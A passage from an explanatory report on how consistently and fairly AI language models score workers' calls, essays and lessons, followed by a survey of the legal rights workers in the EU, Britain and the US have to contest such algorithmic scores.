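Removing the model's variation would now raise it to 0.65, so that variation matters much more when the sample is large. This assumes that none of the model's variation averages out. Random errors average out over 400 calls, but a consistent reaction to one agent, such as mishearing Clarke's accent, does not.

Scoring every call also doesn't help an agent who regularly gets harder customers. Because the disadvantage persists, it looks like a lasting difference in performance, much as teachers' scores looked steadier when they were assigned similar pupils year after year. Comparing each call with others of the same type, as in Evans and Dawes's example, corrects only for recorded differences.

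### The same model scoring the same work twice

In the largest recent experiment on repeated scoring, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from four companies score 2,377 pupils' essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. On the Portuguese essays, differences between one model's repeated scores made up only 7.8 per cent of the total variation. Nine models needed one scoring to reproduce their own results with a reliability of at least 0.80, and the other three needed two.

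Much of the remaining inconsistency came from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Sunkavalli used a common setting of 0.7. At a temperature of 0, one model gave identical scores every time.

Other studies found both better and worse consistency. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a set of AI-written answers three times at temperature 0 and gave 94 per cent of them the same score each time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 made the same judgement on all three attempts in only 61.3 per cent of cases on one set of machine-written texts. On another set, it judged coherence consistently but fluency erratically. An employer who tests a model's consistency on one criterion therefore learns little about its consistency on the others.

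The weakest results come from older models. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) tested five, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, on 67 essays from an Italian psychology course. The median consistency was below 0.30, on a scale where 1 means a model ranks the essays identically each time.

Few of these experiments involved people at work. The closest is *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts*, a pilot study in which commercial models scored how dental students talked to children during real treatment. The models agreed moderately with a member of the teaching staff but gave different scores to the same transcript.

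### Changing the prompt or the model

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how a model can repeat itself almost exactly and still give unreliable scores. The data are invented, so they illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about any real model. Three models score 120 pieces of writing, using four wordings of the same instructions, five times each. The variation that matters for ranking the pieces is:

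| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between the pieces | 1.089 |
| Different models preferring different pieces | 0.154 |
| Different wordings preferring different pieces | 0.052 |
| Particular combinations of model and wording | 0.072 |
| Differences between repeated runs | 0.108 |

The total is 1.475. Repeating one model with one wording counts only the last source as error, which gives an agreement of 1.367 ÷ 1.475, or 0.93. But the employer could equally well have bought another model or worded the instructions differently. Counting those choices as error reduces the reliability to 1.089 ÷ 1.475, or 0.74.

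The example also shows that, when the number of runs is limited, varying the model and wording improves reliability more than repeating the same setup. Running the same model with the same wording five times raises reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

In Sunkavalli's results with real essays, the average scores of the most generous and the harshest model were 219 points apart for the same essays, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation ignores how harsh a marker is overall, so an employer who chose a model by its correlation with supervisors' marks would not notice this difference. On the English essays, the gap between the most generous and the harshest model was 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while two trained people differed by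 about 1 per cent. The models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people after Sunkavalli allowed for the fact that eleven models will naturally spread more widely than two people.

Upgrades changed the scores too. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest of the 12 models, scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest change was 19 points. Companies have since released newer models, but in these pairs the newer version was not reliably closer to the human marks.

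Changes like these matter most when a score has to pass a fixed mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human marks to correct the model's harshness. The share of wrongly failed essays fell to 10 per cent, but the model now wrongly passed 16 per cent, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong. Some of these apparent mistakes may come from errors in the human scores, which were also imprecise.

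Rewording the instructions changed the models' order from generous to harsh more in English (rank correlation 0.56) than in Portuguese (0.89). *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) likewise found that agreement with human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. A call centre therefore cannot assume that a vendor's test results apply to its own scorecard.

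### AI scores of lessons and trained observers

Classroom lessons provide some of the best evidence about AI scores of work, because researchers already have recordings, established rubrics and trained observers whose scores they can compare with the models' scores.

In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), which rates ten aspects of teaching from 1 to 7. They filmed and transcribed lessons in Hong Kong kindergartens, then gave the model the CLASS manual and example transcripts with human scores. The model scored 71 new observations, and its agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.68. On this measure, 0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement for trained human raters ranged from 0.67 to 0.86.

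By kappa, the model seems almost as good as the weaker human raters, but the correlations within each aspect of teaching were only 0.03 to 0.44. This is probably because the kappa combines all ten aspects, and some always get higher scores than others. Human raters' scores averaged 7.0 for the absence of a negative atmosphere and 2.4 for developing children's understanding of concepts. A model that gave every teacher the typical score for each aspect would agree quite well with the raters overall but would be useless for telling teachers apart.

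The model's scores correlated best with human ratings for a warm atmosphere (0.44) and worst for how productively the class used its time (0.03). This makes sense because the model read transcripts, which capture warmth in what a teacher says better than they capture the use of time, while the human raters had watched the videos. Without the same correlations between pairs of human raters, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model. The recordings were also easier to work with than those most workplaces would supply, because the researchers excluded 83 per cent of the videos and kept only clear ones, mostly with a single teacher. Fong and colleagues recommend such scores for preliminary screening and teachers' own reflection, and advise against using them for high-stakes evaluation.

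Agreement between human observers can also be poor. In *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025), observers who rated classroom discussion had an average weighted kappa of 0.33, with 0.51 on whether the teacher directed the discussion and 0.23 on the quality of the teacher's questions. A model trained on human ratings averaged 0.36 from transcripts alone, scoring higher than the observers on question quality (0.39) and lower on who directed the discussion (0.36). Replacing a principal's rating with such a model might lose little accuracy, but neither would be a sound basis for dismissing a teacher after one lesson.

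Observers can also be wrong about which lessons help pupils, so AI scores that agree with theirs may still miss good teaching. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, therefore compared AI scores with teachers' value-added scores. They asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of American mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds on seven aspects of teaching. The transcripts came from a research project that also had ratings from certified observers and value-added scores for the same teachers.

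The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Models that came closer to the observers' ratings were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and many of the models' ratings were negatively correlated with value-added scores. Even excellent ratings would have had a weak correlation with these scores, because the scores are noisy and part of one lesson gives little information about a whole year. But noise alone should pull correlations towards zero, so it does not easily explain the negative ones.

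Hardy and Kim also combined the models, either by counting only the ratings on which three models agreed or by giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge. Both methods often made the ratings match pupils' learning less closely. The models had probably learned similar ideas about what good teaching sounds like from similar text. An employer who checks one model's score with a second model may therefore only repeat the first one's mistake.

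Choosing a better model or prompt would not have helped much, since the choice of model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in error and the choice of prompt about 2 per cent. About a third came from how particular lessons combined with other factors, so a model that did well on one transcript could do badly on another.

Models do better on some other tasks. *Impact of automated scoring on interpreting performance and self-regulated learning* describes research on student interpreters, including 168 exam recordings, in which ChatGPT's scores for faithfulness to the original speech correlated above 0.8 with human scores. An interpretation can be compared with the original speech, but a mathematics lesson has no equivalent reference. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), which reviewed studies from 2022 to August 2025, concluded that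 agreement was "highly context-dependent".

### Accent, gender, disability and past scores

The most direct test of whether AI scores treat different groups of workers alike comes from call centres. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real transcripts, such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern. They then asked again after changing details that should not matter, for example by replacing "Michael" with "Priya", adding expressions such as "Inshallah", or mentioning that the agent used a screen reader. Between 5.4 and 13.0 per cent of the answers changed, depending on the model.

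These figures count changes in either direction, so they do not show that the models were harsher on any particular group. Suppose 8 per cent of an agent's results change when the name does. If half go from pass to fail and half from fail to pass, the agent's pass rate stays the same, but if all go from pass to fail, it drops by 8 points, more than four times the standard error for 400 calls. Some answers would probably have changed even if the researchers had asked twice about the same transcript.

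The researchers also varied how warmly agents expressed themselves, for example by replacing "I see" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". They counted any resulting change in the answer as unfair. An employer could reasonably disagree, because sounding sympathetic may be part of the job, though the case for ignoring a name or a screen reader is much stronger.

Information about an agent's past had the largest effect. When the researchers included earlier scores or coaching notes in the prompt, up to 16.4 per cent of a model's answers changed. This would make a bad score partly self-confirming, as when a principal's rating of a lesson follows the teacher's value-added score. An employer can avoid this by leaving the agent's history out of the prompt. Instructions to be fair produced only modest improvements. Larger models were more consistent, but a model's accuracy did not predict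 its fairness. The researchers worked at Observe.AI, a company that makes call-centre software, and compared the models only with one another, so the study doesn't show whether they are more or less biased than the human supervisors they would replace.

Accent is harder to study with transcripts because they leave it out, although transcription errors can bring its effects back. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested AI systems that listen to speech directly, but it measured how helpfully they answered people with different accents. Accent made no significant difference overall, though one system's helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for speakers with a southern British accent than for those with an eastern European one. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of how accent or spoken dialect affects workers' scores.

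Hiring studies show why it is risky to guess which group a model will favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave models pairs of applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race. Four models released between February and April 2026 preferred Black applicants by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points, though the smallest gap could have been due to chance. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews a study of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models favoured women, but adds that the direction of the bias may depend on how the employer frames the task. These results concern who gets an interview and may not apply to scores of work.

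### Tests that employers could borrow from research on teachers

Random assignment is easier in a call centre than in a school. Principals had to agree to swap whole classes for a year, and many pupils then moved. A call lasts a few minutes, and an employer can send each one to a randomly chosen agent.

Suppose one agent's pass rate is usually 8 points above a colleague's, and the gap shrinks to 6 points in a month when calls are assigned at random. The slope is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, so about a quarter of the usual gap came from differences in their customers. The employer would need many pairs of agents to be confident of this, because the gap between two agents with 400 calls each has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

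This test would not detect a model that scores an agent lower because of their accent, since the model would do that even if customers were assigned at random. The employer would also need a result that the model does not score, such as repeat calls.

A second test looks for something that the worker cannot affect, as researchers did when they calculated teachers' effects on pupils' height. In a call centre, this could be the customer's mood before the agent has spoken. Suppose 30 per cent of callers are angry at the start. With 400 random calls each, agents' shares of angry callers should have a standard deviation of:

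**√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 points**

If the actual standard deviation is 6 points, then chance cannot explain most of the variation, and some agents are getting angrier customers than others. The employer can estimate how large these differences are by subtracting the variance due to chance, which leaves a standard deviation of √(6² − 2.3²), or about 5.5 points.

Repeated measurement can recover all four shares of the invented example at the start of this section:

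| Comparison | What the two scores share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same calls, scored twice | Lasting performance, real change and sample | 0.85 |
| Two separate samples of the same agents' calls from one month | Lasting performance and real change | 0.45 |
| Samples from two different years | Lasting performance | 0.30 |

The model's own variation is 1 − 0.85, or 0.15. Luck in the sample is 0.85 − 0.45, or 0.40, and real change is 0.45 − 0.30, or 0.15. Researchers made the second and third comparisons for teachers by splitting classes at random and comparing scores from successive years. If the model reacted to an agent the same way every time, that reaction would still count as lasting performance, so the employer would have to check for it separately, using human raters or altered transcripts.

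Having the old and new versions score the same small sample of work can be enough to check an upgrade. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while reliably detecting the smallest change took about 100.

No study appears to have published a year-to-year correlation of workers' AI scores, the measure that showed how unstable teachers' scores were. An employer with two years of recordings could calculate it if the same version of the model scored both years with the same instructions. Otherwise, a low correlation could reflect changes in the software rather than in the workers' performance.

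## What workers can demand when an algorithm scores them

The Houston teachers worked for a public body, so they could use the constitutional right to due process to challenge scores they had no way to check. A private call centre can use an equally secret calculation without violating that right, which binds only government. In every US state except Montana, a private employer can generally dismiss someone without a reason or a hearing, as long as the motive is not an illegal one such as race or union activity. A union contract may give workers more protection. Other private workers depend on legislation, which protects them much more in Europe than in the United States.

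### Five tests from the teacher cases

In the Houston opinion, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas started from minimum standards that a federal appeals court had set in 1970. A teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error, who the witnesses are, and what they say. The teacher must also have a meaningful chance to respond within a reasonable time, before a tribunal with academic expertise and apparent impartiality. Texas law added a right to bring a representative and cross-examine witnesses. These rights did little to help teachers challenge their scores, because nobody at the hearing could verify them.

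The teachers' experience suggests five tests of contestability, a scored person's practical ability to see the grounds of a score, test it and get an error corrected:

1. The worker knows that the score exists and what it can affect.
2. The worker can see the inputs, such as the class list or the calls that the score covers.
3. The worker, or someone independent, can check the calculation.
4. A reviewer has the authority and the information to change the result.
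5. The employer can correct one score without recalculating everyone else's.

Houston fully met only the notice test. Its teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs, but they had little chance to check the score or get it corrected.

### What counted as human involvement in Amsterdam

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers private companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may still make them if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person speak to a human, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, for these automated decisions, meaningful information about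 the logic involved.

Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola tested these rights in the Dutch courts, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two employees then made the decision, under protocols that required them to consider other facts.

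The district court accepted this process, ruling that a unanimous decision by two employees after an investigation was meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber said that a team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the court had no examples or figures showing that the team ever contacted a driver after a first suspension and took the conversation into account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's conclusion that Uber had not shown the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act".

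The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber closed the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible. An interview is useful evidence because it leaves a record and lets the driver mention something the software missed, such as a road closure that explains a detour. But it does not prove that the interviewer was willing to change the result, because the company's files would look the same if the interviewer had already decided.

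### How much of the calculation a company must explain

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), by Metikoš, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, explains that the appeal court also required the companies to tell drivers the factors behind a decision and the weight of each at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court held that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, because a partial explanation could protect the secrets.

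*Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that, besides dismissals, the court treated several other processes as automated decisions, including allocating rides, calculating pay, rating drivers and estimating the probability of fraud. Ola also had to supply certain data in a machine-readable form, and WageIndicator reports that PDF files did not qualify. The format matters to a driver who wants to recalculate an average over thousands of trips.

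Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The appeal court applied the right to an explanation only to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objected that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human formally decides, and pointed out that Austria's data-protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. In two later judgments, the EU's Court of Justice moved toward that broader view.

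The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sends banks an estimate of how likely a person is to repay a loan. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the estimate counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the loan. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still apply to an employer whose manager signs off whatever the software recommends. The employer would have a stronger argument that it doesn't apply if the manager listened to the calls and often disagreed with the software.

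In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see.

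The remedy in Houston was to overturn the policy, while the European approach lets the employer keep using the score and gives the worker an explanation. But an accurate explanation can still miss the fault. Clarke, the invented call-centre agent whose accent the software misheard, passed 85 per cent of 400 calls, 3 points below the team's average. The employer could truthfully say that 12 more passes would have brought Clarke up to the average. Clarke would not learn from this that the software had wrongly failed 12 calls because of the accent.

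### The fine of August 2026

Regulators can enforce the same rules without a worker suing. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending and deactivating drivers automatically. The case began in 2020, when a French human-rights association complained to France's regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

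Uber said it would appeal. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is a small number, but each of those drivers lost all income from the app. If passengers had marked a driver down for an accent, nobody had a chance to notice before an automatic cut-off.

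The fine came six years after the complaint, which is far too slow by the 1970 standard for teachers, which called for a hearing within a reasonable time. It concerned events from 2018 to 2022 and does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### The Platform Work Directive and its deadline

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is meant to give app workers faster protection. It contains the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency, according to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and that only a human may suspend or dismiss them. These rules also protect people who are genuinely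 self-employed.

The Directive covers decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone, which closes much of the gap Metikoš described. A worker can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned written reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

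Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before they change these systems. Simet and Bacciarelli illustrate the need with a 2020 case in which a Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The rule itself was unfair, so correcting the arithmetic would not have helped those riders.

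EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by 1 December, and the fourth country appears to be Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

The delay matters because a worker generally cannot rely on an unimplemented directive in a lawsuit against a private company. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistle-blower directive late. These cases put pressure on governments but do not restore a worker's account.

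The Directive also covers only platforms. Germany's labour ministry does not currently plan to extend the Directive's rules to other workplaces, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). A German call-centre agent will therefore have to rely on the GDPR, any union or works council agreement, and the EU's AI Act.

### The AI Act's delayed duties

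The AI Act treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Pannini and Benassi note that its requirement for human oversight of these systems takes effect in December 2027. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and tell workers and their representatives before starting to use such a system.

When Metikoš wrote in 2023, the draft EU AI Act gave people no right to an explanation when a system judged them. The final Act includes that right for decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly serious effects, even if the decision is not fully automated. But the Act gives workers no general right to appeal against a score, so they would have to find that right in the GDPR or national employment law.

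Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, including the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover software that judges emotion from a written transcript. A call centre therefore could not lawfully use software to mark an agent down for sounding irritable, but the ban would not stop it from using software to mark the agent down for irritable words.

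### Rules in Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant automated decisions on more grounds than before, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards apply only where no human was meaningfully involved, so British workers, like the Uber drivers, may have to dispute whether one was. Britain has no law specifically on AI, as Pannini and Benassi point out, but an employee with two years' service can challenge an unfair dismissal before a tribunal.

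American rules vary from place to place. California's privacy regulator adopted regulations in 2025 that cover automated decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal at larger businesses, which have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses will have to notify workers before using such a system. Workers can ask how it reached a decision about them, though the business can withhold trade secrets from its explanation. The business must also let them opt out or, in many cases, offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules don't apply if a human understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. This definition of human involvement resembles the Amsterdam court's approach.

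Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but the legislature has since postponed and amended it. The original version would have given people who received an adverse decision the reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human.

Some of the most specific American protections are local. Seattle's app-based drivers, for example, are better protected against algorithmic decisions than most American office workers. Since January 2025, the city has required app companies to have a human review a deactivation, give the worker the records behind it and, in most cases, give 14 days' notice. The worker can then challenge the decision through the company's own procedure.

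The main laws compare as follows on the five tests:

| Test | GDPR | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 2018 | December 2026, but most countries are late | December 2027 for most duties | January 2027 |
| Notice of the score | For fully automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to inputs | Copy of personal data | Copy of work data | No new right | Copy of personal data |
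| Check on the calculation | Explanation; courts and regulators can see secrets | Explanation; representatives can use an expert | Explanation | Explanation without trade secrets |
| Reviewer who can change the result | For fully automated decisions | Yes | Oversight, but no individual appeal | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
| Correction of one score | Correction of wrong personal data | Correction or compensation | No new right | Correction of wrong personal data |

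None of these laws clearly gives workers what the Houston judge thought teachers needed, which was the means to test the calculation for themselves.

### How often reviews find mistakes

The best available figure on reversed deactivations comes from a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas (Simet and Bacciarelli). Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them of wrongdoing.

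The survey probably overstates the share of drivers who were cleared. Drivers who got their accounts back are easier to find than those who had to look for other work, and a company may restore an account because it cannot prove fraud. But a high share of mistaken flags is plausible even if the software is good. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drivers commit fraud. The software catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 980 honest drivers, or about 20 people. More than half of the 38 flagged drivers are innocent, although the software classified about 98 per cent of all drivers correctly.

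Reviewers would miss these mistakes if they trusted the software over contrary evidence, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The record on teachers suggests that whether reviewers defer to a score depends partly on what they know and what incentives they have. New York City's principals, who had watched their teachers at work, sometimes backed tenure despite a low score. Houston's principals had a reason to agree with the score, because their own evaluations depended partly on whether low-scoring teachers left.

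The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is not enough to tell whether they are deferring to the software. If they uphold 96 of 100 failed calls, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may be copying it. To find out, an employer could take 50 calls that experts consider good, mark them as failures and add them to the reviewers' queue. Reviewers who uphold 45 of these failures are giving workers almost no protection. The employer could also have reviewers judge each recording before they see the software's score.

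Reviewing also takes time. If 50 agents each take 400 calls a month and the software gives 12 per cent of the calls a failing score, reviewing all 2,400 failed calls at ten minutes each would take 400 hours a month, the work of two and a half full-time staff. Most employers will therefore review calls only on request, which favours workers who are willing to complain. Most New York City teachers, for example, never used the website where they could check their class lists.

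Appeals also tend to correct only scores that are too low, since workers have little reason to challenge generous ones. If the employer ranks its agents, those who never appeal can fall behind colleagues who do, even if the software treated them all alike.

Individual appeals work badly against bias. Clarke would have to pick out the 12 wrongly failed calls among 60 failures, win each appeal, and do it again the next month. A single agent could easily mistake the pattern for bad luck, but a union that could compare the scores of all the agents with similar accents would see it more clearly. The right to consultation and shared data may therefore help Clarke more than the right to a review.

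### Whether workers think the process is fair

Workers also care about the process itself, apart from whether it corrects mistakes. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) summarises a review of nine studies of AI performance evaluation published between 2019 and 2025. The systems were generally more consistent and better at prediction than the methods they replaced, but this did not by itself make employees trust them or think them fair. Employees viewed the systems more favourably when they could understand and question an evaluation, when the data were relevant to the job, and when they had a say in how the employer introduced them. Close surveillance often made employees feel less autonomous and less fairly treated, even if they thought the technology worked.

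The findings agree with those from the British call centres, but nine studies are a small base, and perceived fairness is not the same as accuracy. A polite appeal process could win employees' trust even if it seldom changes a score, and employees could distrust an accurate system because nobody has explained it to them.

Employees' influence on the design depends on when the employer consults them. In many of the call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, management consulted workers' representatives only after it had decided to adopt the software. By then the representatives had little influence over how the scores would affect pay or discipline.
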